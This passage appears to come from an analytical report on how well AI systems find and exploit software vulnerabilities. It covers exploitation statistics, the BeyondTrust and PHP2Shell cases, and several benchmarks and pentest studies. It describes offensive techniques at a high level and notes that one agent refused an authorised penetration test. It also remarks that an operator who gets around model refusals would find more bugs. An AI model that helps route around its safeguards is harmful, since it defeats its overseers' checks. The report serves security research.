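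Securin's larger ratio is based on only four exploited flaws out of 185. If AI-credited flaws were exploited at the baseline rate, a sample of that size would include four or more exploited flaws about one time in 60. A real excess is therefore likely, but two fewer cases would have halved the ratio.

Google's rate is lower still, at 0.23%, because it recognised fewer flaws as exploited: 141 out of about 61,000, compared with Securin's 208 out of 40,323 over a shorter period. Google's figure covers all disclosures, so it doesn't show whether AI-found flaws are exploited at a different rate, but its risk ratings allow a rough prediction. High-risk flaws made up 3% of disclosures but 75 of the 141 exploited flaws, so attackers exploited about 4% of high-risk flaws and only 0.1% of the rest. Since AI-found flaws are about as likely as others to be high risk, attackers should exploit them at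 a similar rate. If all the other exploited flaws were medium risk, the rate for AI-found flaws would be about 1.5 to 1.7 times the overall rate.

Catalogues also differ on whether exploitation is rising. Google counted 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. But The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported in July that the US government's catalogue showed no increase. That catalogue is much narrower. VulnCheck saw attacks on its decoy machines that used 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities in its own catalogue, and the government had listed only 12 of those 61.

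A modestly higher exploitation rate among bugs credited to AI would not necessarily mean that AI finds more dangerous bugs. Researchers direct AI at popular software, which attackers also prefer, and how a flaw was found gets more attention once someone has exploited it. However, the count of exploited bugs among recent AI discoveries will probably grow, because the median delay between publication and evidence of exploitation was 80 days in VulnCheck's data.

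Verma also found public exploits for 29 of the 185 flaws (16%), compared with 4.1% of all 2026 CVEs. The article calls this five times the baseline, but its numbers give a ratio of 3.8. One flaw in the web server nginx had 37 public exploits in just over a week. A public exploit is weaker evidence of danger than an attack, because researchers often publish exploits to demonstrate a flaw, and a company that sells an AI system has an extra reason to do so.

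### Project Glasswing's 23,019 findings

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 and warned that AI-assisted discovery could help attackers hijack systems and steal data. In May it reported 23,019 findings by Claude and opened a public ledger with 1,611 entries. When Garrity wrote his report, he could trace 126 of the findings to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of them.

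Garrity treats these numbers as a sign of hype. They are a reason not to read 23,019 as a count of serious vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, for instance, accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported. But 126 is not a full count of the real vulnerabilities either. Mythos Preview found 271 bugs in Firefox alone, and a finding usually gets a CVE only after someone has checked it, reported it and given the developers time to fix it.

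There is a similar gap at Google Cloud, whose AI system for reviewing code has produced tens of thousands of findings and 12 CVEs, according to SecurityBrief US.

Garrity's stronger complaint is that the ledger had not grown since its launch, even though more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from slow patching and how much from findings that turned out to be wrong or unimportant.

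The single exploited flaw is not much evidence either way, because at VulnCheck's general rate of 1.4%, a group of 126 CVEs would contain fewer than two exploited flaws on average. Attackers also cannot learn about a flaw from a disclosure that has not happened. Software makers find many flaws themselves and can prepare a fix before anyone else knows. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 Chrome vulnerabilities in July, according to The Star.

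### BeyondTrust: attacked within four days

CVE-2026-1731 is a flaw in two BeyondTrust products, Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access, which organisations use to give staff and suppliers remote access to computers. An agent built by Hacktron AI found it autonomously. The flaw is an operating-system command injection, in which the server runs part of an attacker's input as a command, and the attacker needs no account.

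GTIG saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its public disclosure and five more groups within seven. Greig reports that between them they gained higher privileges, stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency. Some groups seem to have wanted information and others only computing power.

This is good evidence that autonomous agents find some bugs that attackers would bother to exploit. The product is valuable to attackers for the same reasons a firewall is.

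The BeyondTrust bug is much weaker evidence about hardened targets, because a command injection presents none of the obstacles of a browser exploit. The product was important, but the part that Hacktron's agent broke was poorly defended. The four days measure how fast attackers can use a published flaw, not how fast they could have found it. Without the agent's discovery, attackers might not have known about the flaw, or one of them might have found it later and used it in secret.

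The case also shows that class alone doesn't determine how dangerous a flaw is. Injection is rare in Securin's AI-credited set, but one of the best-documented attacks on an AI-found flaw used it.

### PHP: a flaw that people had thought too hard to exploit

Two PHP flaws from October 2026 are a better test of memory corruption. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, including every WordPress site. The flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, together called PHP2Shell, are memory errors in PHP's core engine. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* gives each a severity score of 9.2 (critical). An attacker can exploit them without logging in. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated attacks on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, and that the affected versions go back to PHP 5.4.

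Calif, the company whose Thai Duong had reported a severe OpenSSL flaw in April, found the problem during an OpenAI-funded audit in August. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that Calif's researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol, and that an attack takes control of a server's memory within a few dozen requests. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Two teams with similar tools found the same flaws within about two months, so an attacker with those tools might have found them too.

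Exploiting the bugs was harder than finding them. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, says researchers had identified some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said an attacker could not have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". That is probably too strong, because Calif combined the AI with human expertise, and its researcher Ryan Austin warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Still, AI helped turn a known but apparently harmless weakness into a remote attack on some of the most widely used software on the internet, an ability that the low-severity crashes in OpenSSL had not shown.

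Attackers had some of the details before the patch. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried the exploit on one of its decoy systems on 17 October, four days before disclosure. Amazon could not tell how the attacker got the exploit. The attacker may have found the flaw independently, or details may have leaked from one of the many organisations preparing the fix.

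Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement on 21 October, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by that night. Yet The Vanguard USA reports that the PHP Foundation had seen no successful exploitation by 24 October. Many of the exploits that appeared online did not work, which could explain the difference. The flaws could therefore be listed as exploited in a catalogue that counts attacks on decoys but not in one that requires a confirmed victim, so exploitation rates can also depend on which catalogue is used.

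Defences outside PHP also helped. Cloudflare had filter rules working about nine hours before the disclosure, although Verma had argued that memory errors are hard to block with a firewall and mostly need a change to the source code. Such rules matter most for sites that cannot update. Protos cites an estimate that more than 800,000 internet hosts run versions of PHP too old to ever get a fix.

PHP has no equivalent of a browser's sandbox, so an attacker who controls the PHP process can already read passwords and other data in the server's memory. Like OpenSSL and WordPress core, PHP is only half hardened.

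The case is also some reason to doubt low ratings such as OpenSSL's, which depend partly on how likely exploitation seems. If AI makes difficult exploits easier to build, some of those ratings will be out of date even if the code hasn't changed.

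## Tests in which the target is assigned

In most of the cases so far, somebody picked the target. Calif decided to audit PHP, for example, and XBOW ranked its hosts by expected return. Outsiders rarely learn how many other searches found nothing. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the targets before the search begins and scoring every system on the same ones.

A fixed list of targets supplies parts of the selection model that bounty records lack. It gives the number of targets searched, and if the organisers know of bugs in them, they can calculate the share that the system found. Failures then become informative. In the earlier example, a system with an independent 40% chance of detecting each bug would miss all five on the hard hosts about one time in 13. With 20 such bugs, it would miss all of them about one time in 27,000, so a score of zero would be strong evidence of a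 real weakness.

However, the organisers still choose the list. If they fill it with soft software, a high score says very little about browsers.

### Does success fall as the bounty rises?

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 bugs that had already earned people bounties, and rebuilds the vulnerable versions of the 25 open-source projects that contained them. The projects include curl, the web framework Django and many machine-learning tools. Rewards for reporting the bugs ranged from $40 to $30,485, so the test can show whether agents find only those with small rewards.

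In the Detect task, an agent gets the source code and usually a running copy of the software, but no hint about the bug. It has to write a working exploit. The evaluator runs this exploit on the vulnerable version and a patched one, and normally counts it as a success if it works only on the vulnerable one. In the Exploit task, the agent also gets details of the bug, and in the Patch task, it has to fix the bug without breaking the software.

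Each agent had up to three attempts per task. The best result on Exploit was 67.5%, and the best on Patch was 90%, but no agent found more than five of the 40 bugs unaided.

| Agent | Bugs found, of 40 | Combined bounties | Average bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 5 | $3,720 | $744 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $1,350 | $675 |
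| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $1,025 | $513 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | $1,080 | $1,080 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $125 |
| Custom agents with o3 and GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 | – |
| All agents | 13 | $9,700 | $746 |

The published totals allow a rough test of whether agents succeeded less often on bugs with larger bounties. At least one agent fixed each of the 40 bugs, and the rewards for fixing them total about $14,800. Fixing a bug paid about a quarter as much as reporting it, so the rewards for reporting all 40 come to about $59,000. More than half of that is the single $30,485 bounty. No agent can have found that bug, since the distinct bugs they found were worth only $5,825 in total. The other 39 bugs averaged about $740, almost the same as the $746 average for the agents' 13 successes.

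The agents missed the bug with the highest payout but showed no sign of favouring lower-paying bugs among the rest. Thirteen successes, some of them on the same bug, are too few to rule out a moderate decline in success rate as payouts rise. The prompt also told agents to look for high-severity bugs with high payouts, which may have steered them away from the lowest-paying ones.

There is less evidence on severity. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench*, agents succeeded on bugs with severity scores of 9.1, 8.8, 8.1, 4.3 and 3.9. But it has results for only 28% of the possible pairs of agent and item, and seven of its ten agents have perfect averages, so most failures are probably missing. These results therefore can't show whether success falls as severity rises.

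All ten of those agents run on models from 2025, so the scores are out of date. A new test on the same bugs would be hard to interpret, because current models may have been trained on text about them. This was less of a problem in 2025. Bugs published after the model's training data ended accounted for $7,920 of the $9,700. Agents mentioned a CVE number in 192 of the Detect runs, including runs with hints, and the number was right in 49 of them. Only three of those 49 runs succeeded, and in all three the hint contained the number.

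BountyBench also provides little evidence about hardened targets. Most of its projects are written in Python or JavaScript, where memory corruption is rare, and the largest group of bugs involves broken access control. Bugs that people have already reported may also be easier to find than those that remain.

### Planted bugs and a known total

Organisers can avoid remembered bugs by planting new ones. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this for its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. According to IBM, seven teams' systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects derived from critical-infrastructure software. They found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and produced 43 working patches. They also found 18 real, previously unknown bugs.

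The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, and any one of them may have found a much smaller share. If each system had an independent 25% chance of finding each bug, the seven together would find about 87%. The systems probably found many of the same bugs, so their individual rates were likely higher than 25%, though the total doesn't show by how much.

Planted bugs may also be easier to find than those left in well-reviewed code, because they have not survived years of review and fuzzing. The organisers must be able to prove that each planted bug works, which rules out some obscure ones. A system could therefore find 86% of the planted bugs in a library but a much smaller share of the real ones.

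The 18 real bugs are better evidence about actual software because they had survived whatever review the projects had. But nobody knows how many other bugs the systems missed, and IBM doesn't give the severity of the 18.

The contest's results have probably become easier to reproduce. The security company RunSybil claims, in the title of a June 2026 blog post cited in *SoK* (2026), to have reproduced top results with generally available models and $600. Later models may also have been trained on material from the contest, since its rules required the leading teams to publish their code.

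### Critical findings on soft hosts

BountyBench and the DARPA challenge used copies of software. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead gave ten professional testers and several AI agents the same live university computer-science network of about 8,000 hosts. One of the agents was the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model sends sub-agents to investigate several hosts at once. They ran one version with GPT-5 throughout and another with five different models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

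The study compared what ARTEMIS found in its first ten hours with what the professionals found in about the same time. The table counts the valid findings by their final severity rating in the study. The published list omits the ratings for three of the professionals' findings, but the scores for those findings imply the ratings.

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
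| Ten professionals | 27 (39%) | 12 (17%) | 15 (22%) | 15 (22%) | 69 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 5 (56%) | 2 (22%) | 0 | 2 (22%) | 9 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) | 6 |

The professionals' total counts some bugs several times, because different people found the same ones. The mixed-model version came second overall, behind one professional, on a score that combined severity with technical difficulty.

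On this network, 67% of the findings from the two versions of ARTEMIS combined were high or critical, so the agents did not find mostly minor bugs. The professionals' share was 57%, but with only 15 findings the difference means little.

But the hosts behind those critical findings were soft. ARTEMIS logged in to Dell server controllers that still had the factory password, and found a staff and student directory that anyone could read. It also found a file share that let outsiders plant a backdoor. The professionals' critical findings were often the same or similar. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had strict patching rules, so even an organisation with reasonable security practices can have many soft hosts. None of ARTEMIS's critical findings required it to defeat a sandbox or memory protections.

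The researchers could also see what the agents missed. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web page. ARTEMIS worked from a command line and had trouble with the graphical page. It reported minor configuration errors in TinyPilot and moved on, missing the remote code execution flaw. It also missed an SQL injection that exposed passwords, a stored XSS and a mail server that let anyone send convincing fake emails.

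Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about these four bugs, ranging from a detailed description to just the name of the host. It found each bug at least once. They concluded that the system could carry out the attacks, and that its main difficulty was recognising what to look for.

None of ARTEMIS's 15 valid findings was an XSS, although XSS made up 78% of the valid reports from XBOW's agents on HackerOne. Both systems ran on models from 2025, but ARTEMIS searched a network of servers and devices, while XBOW's agents searched websites and had a validator built for XSS. The kinds of vulnerability an agent typically finds therefore seem to depend heavily on its task and tools.

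Working from the command line sometimes helped ARTEMIS. None of the professionals got into one old Dell controller, because its web page used outdated encryption and modern browsers refused to load it. ARTEMIS logged in with a command-line tool that it had set to ignore the certificate problem.

Some low scores reflected refusals or early stopping rather than a lack of skill. Claude Code found nothing because it refused the task, but ARTEMIS used some of the same models without any refusals. OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes. An operator who can get around refusals and keep an agent running would find more bugs with the same model.

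The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one to two weeks. A single university network can't represent a bank's or a defence contractor's.

### Finding the page and exploiting the bug

An agent that fails to report a website bug may never have reached the vulnerable page, or may have reached it and failed to exploit the bug. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures by running the same web tests with and without giving the agent the vulnerable addresses.

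Their web test has 110 bugs in 15 real applications, including WordPress and the online-shop software PrestaShop. Of these bugs, 56 were publicly known, 18 were previously undisclosed, and 36 were planted. At the lowest level of help, an agent gets only the application's main address. The next level adds the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and the highest adds each bug's type.

GPT-5.5, running in Codex, did best of six systems. With only the main address, it solved 16.1% of the tasks on average over three runs, and 28.2% (31 bugs) in at least one run. Its average rose to 33.0% with hints. The vulnerable addresses alone raised one system's success rate by almost 22 percentage points.

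Exploring the site was therefore a major obstacle. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the bugs that were two steps from the starting page but only 11% of those six steps away. A step might be logging in or placing an order. Bugs many steps away are hard for conventional scanners to find too. But even with hints, GPT-5.5 failed on about two-thirds of the bugs, so it also had trouble exploiting them.

The 31 bugs GPT-5.5 found came from 13 vulnerability classes. Only 14 of the 110 were XSS, so XSS could make up at most 45% of what it found, well below the 78% on HackerOne. An agent can't find bugs almost entirely from one class when the organisers control the mix.

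The agents also found real bugs that the organisers had not listed. GPT-5.5 discovered a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular tool for generating images and other media with AI. An attacker could supply a workflow that wrote files outside the intended folder, and might then be able to take over the service. This bug didn't count towards the score because it wasn't on the list. Scoring against a fixed list shows which bugs an agent missed, but can leave out real discoveries. BountyBench's evaluator has a similar limitation, since it can detect few bugs that the researchers haven't added.

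Liu and colleagues also built eight internal networks with 156 hosts, 113 of them decoys, to test what agents do after breaking in. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of these tasks on average, and 46.3% when it had specific hints such as CVE numbers. In one failure, agents broke into a company wiki but didn't search it for the passwords that would have led to the next machine. This differs from the problem of chaining browser exploits, because the agents already had access to the information they needed.

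Some of the networks had active defences, which the ARTEMIS study lacked. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could change the file and get back in. But the agents also repeatedly attacked honeypots, fake services set up to expose intruders, and triggered warnings in the logs. A real security team might have caught them, though tests with simulated defenders can't show how quickly.

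The test covers a wider range of web bugs than the bounty records do, but its applications are not hardened the way a browser is. Some were already vulnerable to published attacks, and a third of the bugs were planted. Descriptions of the older bugs may have been in the models' training data. The results are a lower bound for current systems, because Liu and colleagues limited each web task to 150 steps and did not test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which Kues used on WordPress core.

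### Assigned bugs in better-defended code

Two tests from May 2026 used targets closer to those the sceptics have in mind. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) used six bugs associated with Anthropic's Mythos Preview announcement, which described findings in systems such as OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux. Three other models each had three attempts to find each bug, given the file or files that contained it.

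GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, covering two of the six bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and the third model never did. Most commonly, a model failed because it settled early on a different suspicion that looked plausible in the code. GPT-5.5 also found one of the six bugs while working on a different task, but that find didn't count towards its score.

These models had a large advantage because they were given the file to read, while a search of the whole operating system would have to choose among thousands. However, they could not run the code, so they could not test their ideas and discard the wrong ones as Mozilla's agents could. The results therefore show that bugs of this kind were still hard for most models in spring 2026, but not how well the same models would do with better tools. David and Gervais say that their results do not refute what Anthropic reported about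 its own system.

In the other test, models try to exploit the 41 known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine that Anthropic also used. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of them in the runs that *ExploitBench* (2026) reports, and on 21 in Anthropic's own runs. GPT-5.5 achieved it on one bug, and only when it ran in Codex, while no other model achieved it on any.

All the models had the same bugs and patches to study, so the gap can't come from a better choice of targets, as it could on a leaderboard. The gap also means that "AI systems" is too broad a category for a claim about hardened targets. In May 2026, that claim would have been roughly right about almost every model on this test but wrong about one.

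### Contests on hardened products

An exploit contest can assign a hardened target and require a working attack on it. A win at Pwn2Own by an autonomous agent would answer several objections, because the bug would be new, the product's defences would be on, and outsiders would see the exploit work.

AI systems have competed in such events, but the public claims can be hard to assess. In 2025, the security platform Xint competed in the DARPA challenge and in ZeroDay Cloud, a contest run by the cloud-security company Wiz. Leano (2026), in *Finding Bugs Isn't Enough*, says the results showed for the first time that language models could find complex logic vulnerabilities as well as an experienced human tester. Leano is writing on Xint's own blog to sell its product. He doesn't name the software that Xint exploited at Wiz's contest or say how much Xint's staff contributed.

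The amount of human work matters more in a contest than in a benchmark. A team may use AI to find a bug and then spend weeks writing the exploit by hand, or do the reverse. The judges see only the finished attack, so a win shows what the team and its tools can do together. To credit the AI alone, the judges would need a record of the work, such as the agent's logs and the instructions people gave it.

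Contests also leave more room for selection than the other tests. Competitors choose which of the listed products to attack, and a team whose agent finds nothing can choose not to enter. The organisers' choice of software limits what can be inferred from a win. A flaw in a database that cloud companies use may be very valuable even if the database has no protection comparable to a browser's sandbox.

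Leano makes a bigger claim about Xint's work outside contests, saying that it found flaws in Apple's and Android's operating systems that could give an attacker something close to administrator control with no action by the user. He adds that the maintainers of products including Linux and the database PostgreSQL have accepted every critical bug that Xint reported. The phone flaws would be strong evidence about hardened targets if independent researchers confirmed that they work as he describes. But Xint chose those targets itself, and a maintainer's acceptance normally confirms that a bug is real, not that anyone has built a reliable attack with it.
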